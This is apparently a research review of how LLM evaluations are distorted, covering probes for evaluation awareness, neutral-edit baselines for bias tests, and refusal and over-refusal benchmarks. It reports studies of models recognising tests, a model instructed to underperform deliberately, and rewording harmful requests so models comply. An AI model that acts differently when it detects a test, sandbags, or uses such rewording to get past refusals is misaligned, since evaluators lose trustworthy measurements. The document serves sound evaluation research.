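*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) extended the probe evidence to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probes were built from 16 pairs of statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every model's AUROC exceeded 0.7, higher than that of probes in random directions. However, the score fell below chance at several layers of the Olmo models, and in the Nemotron model it began at about 0.8 and then dropped to chance. The test set contrasted 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Any trait that MASK items share and WildChat prompts lack would separate the two sets, even if it were unrelated to testing.

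### Separating format from context

Devbunova, in March 2026, tried to find out whether probes respond to a prompt's format or to its context, meaning its use as a test or as a real request. Benchmarks tend to have rigid templates and real users tend to write freely, so an ordinary comparison confuses the two. Devbunova crossed them in a 2×2 design:

1. Test questions in benchmark format came from three exam-style benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
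2. Real requests in free form came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova used only the first message and matched the lengths to those of the exam questions, with 1,076 prompts on each side.
3. For test prompts in free form, Devbunova took the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.
4. For real requests in benchmark format, another model, DeepSeek-V3, recast ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

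The standard probe learned only from the first two groups, as in most earlier work. The paired probe learned from all four, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. These are the shares that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
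| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests recast in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting the template. It classified nearly all user requests rewritten in the template as tests and missed every free-form test prompt. Making the tone more formal without using the template had almost no effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer during rewriting, which at first hid part of the problem. The probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before these answers were removed, and 94–95% afterwards.

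Devbunova interprets the paired result as a sign that the probe had learned the underlying context once format stopped being informative, but the design does not establish this. The real requests all came from ShareGPT and the test prompts from four benchmarks. Devbunova held out a random fifth of the prompts but no complete dataset, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. It could also have used artifacts of the rewriting, because DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten all of the real requests in benchmark format and none of the exam questions.

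The probe's perfect score on the MuTual lines makes this explanation more likely, because the opening line of an everyday dialogue, with the benchmark's question removed, contains little to suggest a test. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing refusal, and neither probe flagged any. A probe that had learned to recognise tests in general should have flagged at least some of them. Training on several sources of each kind and testing on new sources would show whether the remedy works. The experiment would also need repeating on more than one 8-billion-parameter model.

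Nguyen and colleagues used different benchmarks from the study that tested harmful requests, which may explain why the two findings appear to conflict. Devbunova describes their probe as consistently flagging safety benchmarks, but the four datasets they tested were all about deception, and the shorter account of their work, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, refers specifically to deception evaluations. Their probe flagged 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of AI Liar. They suggest that it flagged fewer AI Liar items because these are short and resemble real situations. AdvBench's plain requests are short too. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their probe on statements about evaluation, while the other probe was trained largely on exam questions, so it is unsurprising that the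 second did not flag requests that look nothing like an exam.

The *Model Organism* study supports this explanation. It trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation. With no added system prompt, the trained model marked 90.8% of MMLU questions and none of the HarmBench requests. In its written reasoning, the original model called 34.5% of the MMLU items test questions but never remarked on an intention to evaluate it. On HarmBench, it remarked on such an intention 14% of the time and almost never mentioned a test question. Recognising an exam question and suspecting a trap are different abilities, and a detector for one can miss the other. The training may have exaggerated the contrast, because the study kept only those benchmark examples on which the model had already produced the symbol.

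They then used the symbol to check methods of reading recognition from activations. They tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method, all built from the original model, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. A probe score, high or low, is therefore not a dependable sign of what a model has recognised in a particular item.

### Surface features and partial inputs

Simple classifiers help evaluators find out why items are distinguishable. If prompt length, punctuation or word counts separate constructed items from natural ones, an evaluator has found an artifact without interpreting a model's activations. Noël ran this check on the harmful and harmless instructions that researchers often use to study refusal. Word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, which is partly expected, since harmful requests mention harmful things. But length alone gave 0.799, and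 length has no necessary connection with harm. Matching the lengths, as Devbunova did, removes that cue.

In a partial-input check, the evaluator hides part of each item and tests whether a model can still answer correctly. The hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier are an example. *BenchMarker* (2026) applies this check to multiple-choice exams. It instructs a model to answer from the choices alone and then guess the missing question, and it uses a second prompt to compare the guess with the original question.

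A model can answer correctly without seeing the question even when the item isn't faulty. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering can still do surprisingly well on modern benchmarks from the choices alone. In one item, a choice stood out, and the model no longer succeeded once the researchers made the choices alike. In other cases, the model inferred the missing question and solved it, which takes some of the knowledge the exam is meant to measure. Reading the model's reasoning can help tell these cases apart.

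The same method could locate artifacts in a safety test. An evaluator might remove the harmful request from an agent task and give a classifier only the rest, such as the file names, the available tools and the earlier messages. If the classifier still identified the constructed tasks, rewording the request would not be enough to disguise them.

### False citations and the limits of a null result

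A check may find no difference between constructed and natural items because its classifier is weak, as explained earlier, or because it has too few items. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for software that detects false citations, is a useful case because it contains both kinds of item. Most of its false entries are real references with a field altered, such as the title or author list, but 108 are false citations that people found in actual papers.

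Kim and colleagues compared the synthetic and real entries for nine types of error on title length, number of authors and year. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant difference for six of the nine types. However, they had only about 5 to 20 real entries per type, and they acknowledge that the test was badly underpowered.

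By a rough calculation, with 10 real entries and 30 synthetic ones, the largest gap must reach about 50 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose 80% of the real citations in a sample had at most three authors, compared with 40% of the synthetic ones. That 40-point gap would count as "no significant difference". To show that two groups are alike, a researcher must decide how large a difference is acceptable and then rule out anything larger. For a share near 50%, a study needs about 430 entries of each kind to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point difference, even when the groups are identical.

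Only 13% of the altered entries had more than one wrong field, compared with 79% of the real false citations for which Kim and colleagues had the necessary labels. Their rule-based checker caught 74.7% of false citations with one wrong field and all of those with several. If nothing else differed, it would catch about 78% of a set with the altered entries' mix of single and multiple errors and about 95% of a set with the real mix, so the constructed items would make the checker look worse than it is.

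*HALLMARK* also checks whether surface features can separate false citations from valid ones. A classifier given eight features, such as the number of authors and whether the entry has a digital identifier, reached 58.8% accuracy, against 54.2% for always guessing the more common label. This suggests that simple features do not give away the right answers, which is reassuring for a test of citation checkers. The check did not compare synthetic errors with real ones, so it provides no evidence on whether they resemble each other.

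### Recognition and behaviour

A study has to measure behaviour to show whether recognition affects it, and the few detection studies that did so found a weak connection between the two. Heidari and colleagues had a judge score 3,000 responses from each model for statements that the model was in an evaluation. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such statement. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the judge's, below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models a random direction correlated with the judge's scores at least as well.

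When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction, the models' statements about evaluation became more frequent or explicit, and the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though the activations' normal value along it does not predict what the model writes. But a model might make more statements about evaluation while refusing exactly the same requests, so this result does not show a change in safety behaviour.

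Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering the activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model does not use the representation found by the probe when it underperforms on these questions, though they still propose using probe scores to guide the rewriting of unrealistic prompts. Because the model was told to underperform, the experiment does not show what happens when a model underperforms because it has recognised a test.

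## Experiments that add a neutral edit for comparison

Yang and colleagues used neutral edits to find out how much of a model's apparent response to a patient's gender would occur with any rewording. They began with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They left out questions in which gender is clinically relevant, so an ideal model would never change its answer. In one version of each question they swapped the gendered terms, and in another they had GPT-5.2 reword a randomly chosen sentence.

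An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. If the two edits had the same effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 27% of the time. Without the rewording for comparison, an evaluator might have reported that the patient's gender alters one diagnosis in seven. The 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a gap that would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. The larger model may therefore respond to gender, but the difference is 13 questions out of 919.

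### Matching the size of the edit

Yang and colleagues count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a target edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original. They ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens. If the paraphrase's share differs from the target edit's by more than half a percentage point, the model tries again, up to 50 times. In one 58-token case description, the gender swap changed one token, and so did the matching paraphrase, which turned a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.

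The size of a paraphrase strongly affects how many answers it flips. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their problems at home, and reworded the vignettes by increasing amounts. The model's flip rate rose from 6% when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when it changed 60%. A gender swap that alters 3% of a note could therefore have a real effect and still flip no more answers than a paraphrase that alters 40%. Conversely, an edit that rewrites half the note will usually flip more answers than a one-word control, whatever the edit is about.

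Close matching is feasible only for small edits. In a later experiment on medical triage, 98% of the paraphrases for gender edits came within the half-point tolerance. Only 22% came within it when the target edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, and the rest fell short by 27 points on average. The procedure rejects any paraphrase found to be too large. Paraphrases that are too small make it easier for a target edit to exceed the baseline, so the mismatch cannot explain a null result but could contribute to a positive one.

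Two edits that change the same number of tokens may also disrupt a model to different degrees. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to items from six language tasks and counted how often a model's answers switched between right and wrong. Fluent changes of syntax or style disrupted models more than corruptions such as transposed letters. Similarly, a natural paraphrase used as the neutral edit might disrupt a model more than mechanically replacing "he" with "she", which would make the baseline too demanding.

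### Measures with and without a direction

Flip rate registers a change only when the model's answer crosses from one option to another. Suppose a model's probability of recommending a clinic visit falls from 0.95 to 0.85. It still recommends the visit, so the flip rate is zero. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and *M* is their average, then

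JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. In the example, *M* is 0.90 for the visit and 0.10 against, and JSD is about 0.02.

JSD would have the same value if the probability had risen from 0.85 to 0.95. To capture direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". For item *i*,

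*y*ᵢ(swapped) − *y*ᵢ(paraphrased) = *β* *d*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *y* is the model's log-odds, *d*ᵢ is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male, and *ε*ᵢ is the variation that gender does not explain. A negative *β* means the model is less likely to answer yes about women. This measure records the full fall from 0.95 to 0.85, a shift of −1.2 in log-odds.

Random effects of wording inflate the unsigned measures but tend to cancel in the signed one. Suppose an edit's wording moves the log-odds up or down at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and making a patient female lowers them by a further 0.2 every time. The average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 1.60 with or without the gender effect, and testing more items will not separate the two cases. In the signed average over 1,600 items, the random part shrinks to a standard error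 of 2/√1600 = 0.05, so the gender effect is four times the standard error and easy to detect.

The noise cancels out only if it has no consistent direction. If the female names in a test are all rarer than the male ones, and rare names lower the score, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the gender and rarity effects combined.

Yang and colleagues also compared the measures in simulations, adding effects of known size to the models' real outputs. JSD reliably detected moderate effects that flip rate nearly always missed. When there was no effect, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But JSD requires the model's probabilities for each answer, which developers of closed models such as Claude do not provide. It also does not suit open-ended replies.

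### Earlier bias results, tested again

MedPerturb, a benchmark for medical triage, reported that edits to gender and style influenced models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 vignettes and two Llama 3.1 models, adding matched paraphrases. The target edits swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of it, inserted hesitant phrases such as "I think", or inserted expressive language such as exclamations. For each version, the models answered three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests.

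Five measures of change for each of 24 combinations of edit, question and model gave 120 comparisons between a target edit and its paraphrase. After a correction for the number of tests, five comparisons were significant, all involving expressive language and the smaller model. These five came from only two of the 24 combinations, since the five measures describe the same answers. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

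With a cruder neutral edit, a single fixed sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, several of the effects of hesitant and expressive language became significant. The hesitant and expressive edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, so much of their apparent effect probably came from their size. The gender edits almost never had a larger effect than even this small neutral edit.

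Some evaluators use no neutral edit and control only for randomness in the model's output, by asking the same question repeatedly. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt and found that 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded this sampling noise. The 14 included the gender swap on two questions for the 70-billion-parameter model. Twelve of the 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The paraphrase test used different statistics and was stricter in form, so wording may not explain all twelve, but repetition alone is too weak a control.

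To check that their method could find an effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time and the larger one's 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. Only one of the five measures was significant for the smaller model, and only barely. These controls rule out a method that always or never finds an effect, but they do not establish that it would find a small bias.

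Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, is a harder check because the association of men with higher-status jobs is well documented and probably subtle in any one answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked two Qwen3 models to name the profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance would produce.

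If the model was evenly divided on a biography, a shift of 0.5 in the log-odds would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few biographies were that close to even. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. Although the evidence for a gendered association is strong, the association had little effect on the final answers in this task.

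DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people such as whether to approve a request, gave a more ambiguous result. In 70 of its scenarios, Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 variants that differed in gender, race or age. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, but none of the 14 variants changed the model's output significantly more than matched paraphrases did.

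This is weaker evidence against discrimination than it may appear, because none of the five measures Yang and colleagues used records which way a decision moved. If paraphrases shift decisions by similar amounts in random directions, they can hide a consistent preference for one group, as in the invented example with 1,600 items. Yang and colleagues omitted the regression because they compared each variant with a single reference profile rather than swapping profiles in both directions. They could still compute a signed average over the pairs, which would be more direct evidence about discrimination. They also note that the original DiscrimEval study tested Claude 2.0, so their result does not contradict it.

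The same caution applies to their first analysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 vignettes about pain treatment. GPT-2 Large, the model in the original study, treated demographic groups differently in five of 28 comparisons. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect, but the two effects may differ in size or direction. A separate, more informative signed analysis compared Black and Asian patients with white ones across GPT-2 Large and two Qwen3 models. It found no added tendency to deny treatment relative to matched paraphrases.

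### How much a null result rules out

A model may still be biased even if a gender swap changes its answers no more often than a paraphrase does. A paraphrase that changes a note's meaning can hide the bias, and so can a small sample. By a rough calculation, with 100 answers and flip rates of about 10% for both edits, the rates must differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the corrected threshold that Yang and colleagues used. A test of that size would usually miss a bias that changed the treatment of one patient in twenty.

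Evaluators can estimate what a test would miss by planting a bias of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. They then planted disparities in the rankings of emergency cases. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero.

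They also set a margin in advance, based on the largest ranking penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid, which was 0.067 places in a ranking of four. After enlarging the hiring sample, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black-sounding names. In the lending and emergency samples, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, so a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study remains possible there.

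Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, and the models always ranked the copies equally. The models also tied every neutral set, in which the names suggested the same group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, they described 89% of both kinds of set as tests of fairness or bias. Near-identical applications were evidently enough to suggest a fairness test, even without a racial contrast. Without the neutral sets, the first result could have suggested that models hide their preferences once they notice a test of racial bias.

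Vohra and Ravikiran disguised other comparisons by using applications of varying quality. The models' responses then identified the task as a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time. When a multiple-choice question listed a fairness test as an option, the models selected it for 70% of the disguised comparisons and 74% of the placebo comparisons, which had no demographic contrast. Without the placebo, an evaluator could have mistaken the effect of offering that option for evaluation awareness.

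A mistake in one follow-up test shows why the two sides of a comparison need the same underlying items. With reworded instructions, applications with Black-sounding names averaged 3.01 out of 5, and those with white-sounding names averaged 3.43. But the schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black-sounding names, and the gap disappeared when both groups received the same applications.

Subtracting a neutral baseline is also open to an ethical objection. If changing a name affects the output no more than a random rewording does, the model may favour no group, but an applicant could still lose a job because of a name. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, call this *symmetric instability* and treat it as a harm in itself. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name, and ran each version twice with different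 random seeds to measure noise.

Each summary ended with a sentence on the applicant's suitability. When GPT-4o-mini judged applicants by that sentence alone, no group did consistently worse. But among sets of eight summaries that differed only in name, 14.0% had scores at least two points apart on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.4% when the judge read the résumés. A signed average would not show this instability because the increases and decreases cancel out.

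However, in 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change of tone, a new random seed did too, so most of the instability was not specific to names. Nghiem and colleagues also found fewer large changes between names of the same race than between names of different races, and concluded that the demographic contrast was responsible. But their same-race pairs shared a surname, so those swaps changed less text. A comparison matched for the amount of text changed would replace both the first name and the surname in every pair.

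Even when an edit clearly changes a model's answers, the change may be appropriate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared the effects of edits with differences between real people. They had 37 models answer a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail of the employee's profile. Changing the job role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 among real employees. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06. A model that ignored job role would simulate the survey less accurately, whereas a hiring tool that responded to race would be unfair.

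### Templates and unstated norms

Many bias tests fill a gap in a fixed sentence, or template, with the names of different groups. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reworded templates from earlier work without changing their meaning, to examine whether the measured bias depends on the template. The words that fill the gap cause another problem. English-language writers often mention when a person is Black but not when a person is white, a pattern that linguists call *markedness*. A template that states race in both cases therefore produces one familiar phrase and one unusual one.

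Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that this mismatch can make measurements of bias misleading. In an earlier version, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), they trained models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One template described a cartoonist of a stated race as a person who draws cartoons, which is neutral whatever the race.

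On one set of templates, most of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups. The pattern was broadly similar for models given the task in a prompt without special training. Kohankhaki and colleagues think the models were more likely reacting to an unusual phrase than showing bias against white people.

They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments did not vary how unusual a phrase was while holding race constant. The problem may also have shrunk, since the gap between the most and least affected groups was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B but 0.020 for the later Llama-3-8B. As an alternative to templates, they point to studies that identified people's groups from metadata or self-identification, without adding a label to the text.

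If the hypothesis is right, a matched paraphrase would not remove the artifact, because the odd phrase occurs in every sentence about white people and pushes the score in the same direction each time, so the effect would not average out. A better control would insert an irrelevant adjective in the same place. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) did this with the word "standing". In a selection task with five models, "standing" lowered the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.008, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102.

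Here the racial terms had a larger effect than the neutral edit, unlike most of the demographic edits that Yang and colleagues tested. But a comparison with one neutral word does not show what effect another adjective would have, particularly one that is as unusual as the racial terms or gives the model as much information about the person. It also does not separate the effect of a person's race from the effect of mentioning race at all.

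The choice of group term can also change the meaning of a sentence. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) inserted terms for seven groups into each of 421 templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers. For every template, they compared a model's errors for one group with its average for the other six. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. When they added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps were 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

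Some of this gap may be a reasonable response to the wording. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A model can therefore read a threat against the first as personal and the same threat against the second as hateful. This does not explain every error, since Hy4 also missed statements about women in general, such as "Women are just so sickening."

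Comparing harmless statements within the same template removed much of an apparent bias. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess error for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Eight of its 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

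### Traces of the original in edited pairs

Evaluators often report how many pairs a model gets entirely right because they assume this reveals more than its accuracy on single items. Wang and Song tested this assumption on the film reviews that crowd workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues. DeepSeek Flash was right about 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. It got both right in 87.7% of pairs, close to the 87.9% (0.955 × 0.920) expected if errors on the two versions were independent.

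Across the four models and both datasets, pair accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of what would be expected if errors were independent, so it added little to the two separate accuracies. The correlation between errors within a pair was more useful. It was close to zero for the film reviews but reached 0.55 for Hy4 on HateCheck pairs whose correct label stayed the same. When Hy4 missed a hateful statement about women, it tended to miss the misspelled variant too, which suggests a stable fault rather than random error.

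The models correctly classified 78% to 90% of the film reviews that workers had changed from negative to positive, compared with 94% to 98% of all other reviews. All four models misclassified the same 170 texts. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such text would be expected. Of the 170, 83 were negative reviews edited to be positive, and the models' explanations consistently mentioned remaining negativity or sarcasm.

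An editor who changes "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review may leave in a complaint about the film's length. The edited review is then labeled positive even though its message is mixed, and a model that classifies it as negative may be right. Such items understate a model's accuracy on ordinary positive reviews. An evaluator who edits a harmful request to make it harmless may also leave in its threatening tone.

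## Experiments that reword a request or add realistic context

Neutral edits show how much a model's answers would change with any rewording. Researchers can also look for an artifact by removing the feature they suspect, for example by cutting alarming words or adding context to a bare question, and rerunning the test. If the score changes, it depended on how the evaluator had presented the item. Showing that the new score is closer to real behaviour is harder, because the edit may also have changed what the model is being asked to do.

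### Alarming wording and refusal

AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (200 in its standard set) are two of the most widely used refusal tests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that "step-by-step instructions", "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" were among the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets combined. Some of these expressions are alarming in any context, while others, such as "step-by-step", are alarming only next to a harmful goal. Golchin and Wetter argue that people who plan harm rarely incriminate themselves so plainly. That is plausible, but they do not compare the phrases with a collection of real harmful requests, so it is unknown how much the wording of the tests differs from that of real requests.

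They also measured repetition. They used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to any other request reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench items were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates compared with 3.5% in its mathematics sample. The AdvBench figure depends heavily on the threshold, since a little over half of the items were unique at 0.95. Many AdvBench items are short commands that open in the same way, which raises their similarity even when the crimes differ.

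Repetition makes a score less precise than it would be with the same number of independent items. When Golchin and Wetter kept one item from each group of near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 AdvBench items remained. For a model that refuses 90% of requests, the usual 95% margin of error is 2.6 percentage points with 520 independent items and 4.1 with 207. Repetition also gives extra weight to whichever crimes happen to recur.

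Models refused far less often once Golchin and Wetter removed the overt wording. Across ten models, the average share of items that got a harmful and usable reply rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

This result shows that the original tests overstate safety only if the reworded items kept the same harm. The scoring guards against one way the harm could be lost, which is a reply that no longer serves the original harmful aim. The judge, GPT-5.1, received a description of that aim and had to rate such a reply as safer. It also rated whether a person could use the reply's details in practice. Three experts rated 100 replies, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 90% of the safety ratings and 94% of the practicality ratings. Pairs of experts agreed less often, on 82% and 77% of these ratings respectively. Most of the replies counted as harmful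 therefore probably did contain harmful material.

But these checks concern the replies, and a request can lead to dangerous information while giving little sign of a bad purpose. The judge knew the original aim, but the model had to infer it from the new wording. A model that answers may have failed to recognise the aim, which is a different fault from recognising it and helping anyway. It would help to separate these faults if people who had not seen the original requests read the reworded ones and said what they thought the requester wanted.

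The experiment also had no neutral edit, a comparison version that changed as much text but left the alarming words in place. The rewriting changed the structure of the requests as well as their vocabulary, so some of the 84-point rise on AdvBench may have nothing to do with the alarming words. The reworded items are constructed too, and real requests may resemble either version. If half of real requests were like the AdvBench originals and half like the reworded items, models would give harmful replies to about 46% of them.

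Whether a model refuses can also depend on what the request asks it to produce. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered a request for something usable, such as instructions or code. The requests came from collections of harmless and controversial prompts rather than plainly harmful ones. Jordan had each request rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then never refused in four new attempts. About 29 such cases would be expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Jordan acknowledges that the study did not include paraphrases that still asked for the usable content, so incidental changes of wording may account for part of the effect.

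### Harmless requests made from harmful ones

Evaluators of over-refusal need harmless requests that a cautious model might decline, and a random sample of ordinary prompts contains very few. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, produced 80,000 of them automatically:

1. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic "seed" requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
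2. The same model rewrote each seed as five requests that were meant to be harmless but to sound suspicious.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. If they flagged it, another model answered it, and the request stayed in the benchmark if the voters found the answer safe.
4. For a smaller hard set, Cui and colleagues kept the requests that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

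The rewriting left traces in the requests. Cui and colleagues told Mixtral to avoid words such as "legal" and "safe", but one published request for help accessing restricted data still includes the phrase "in a legal and authorized manner". Someone with permission to use the data would have little reason to add that.

A more serious problem is that some rewrites may still be harmful. Cui and colleagues checked the three voting models against expert labels and found that the models passed 16% of toxic requests and rejected 4% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewrites were toxic, 16 toxic and 864 harmless requests would pass, and about 1.8% of the benchmark (16/880) would be toxic.

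That share is small for the whole collection but could be large for the hard set. It amounts to about 1,450 requests, more than the 1,319 in the version of the hard set that Jordan used. Keeping only the items that models refuse also raises the proportion of faulty ones. If 40% of the leftover toxic requests met the selection rule, they would make up 44% of the hard set.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar share in a user study for *ORFuzz*. They showed 20 volunteers a tenth of the hard set, along with replies from five models, and asked whether each request was toxic. The majority considered about half of the requests toxic. On average, 53% of the raters judged a hard-set request toxic, counting "not sure" as half a vote. The figure was 17% for the harmless part of XSTest, a handwritten prompt set, and 86% for the requests that Cui and colleagues had labelled toxic.

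The volunteers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Their agreement was only moderate, and they split nearly evenly on about a third of the hard-set requests. One such request was for instructions on making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. Half of the volunteers considered it harmless, while the others suspected fraud. Nearly all objected to a question about expressing controversial opinions online undetected, although a dissident might have good reason to ask it. Raters who see only a suspicious phrase may be reacting to the same artifact as the models.

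The two groups also used different standards. Cui and colleagues count a refusal as wrong whenever a safe and useful answer is possible, whereas the volunteers judged the request itself. A model could answer the question about controversial opinions by explaining how to protect one's privacy, so the item may be valid by Cui and colleagues' standard but not by the volunteers'. Zhang and colleagues were also introducing a competing benchmark. Even so, the gap between 1.8% and about half is too large for an evaluator to treat every refusal on the hard set as a mistake.

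On the hard-set sample, using the benchmark's labels instead of the volunteers' judgments more than doubles the measured over-refusal rate of Gemma-2, a small Google model. The volunteers classed about 76% of its replies as refusals, but only 32% of the requests were both refused and judged harmless by majority vote.

Mislabelled items also affect one of the benchmark's main conclusions. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how often they refused toxic requests and by how often they refused the supposedly harmless ones in the hard set. The rankings had a correlation of 0.89, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But if many of the supposedly harmless requests are harmful, a model that correctly refuses harmful requests will score high on both measures, and part of the correlation will come from the labelling errors.

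Selecting items that models refuse also exaggerates differences between models. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full collection and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. On the hard set the rates were 99.8% and 57.4%, so the gap grew from 24 to 42 points. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the full collection as a better guide to normal use.

The full collection has the opposite weakness. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, compared models' internal activations and found that many of the 80,000 requests produce activations close to those of plainly harmless requests, which models seldom refuse. Their own benchmark, MORBench, also starts from toxic seeds and keeps the rewrites whose activations most resemble those of requests that several models refuse. This takes far fewer trials than testing every candidate, but resemblance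 to refused requests is no evidence that a rewrite is harmless. To screen out harmful requests, MORBench relies on a moderation step like the one in OR-Bench, so it may concentrate harmful items in the same way.

Results from August 2026 suggest that alarming words alone no longer cause many refusals. Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the prompts from ten public benchmarks. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, although many of these contain words such as "kill" used innocently. They refused 6% to 33% of the OR-Bench hard set and 60% to 98% of HarmBench. However, XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar prompts. The models may have refused more of the OR-Bench hard set because its requests are subtler or because more of them deserve refusal.

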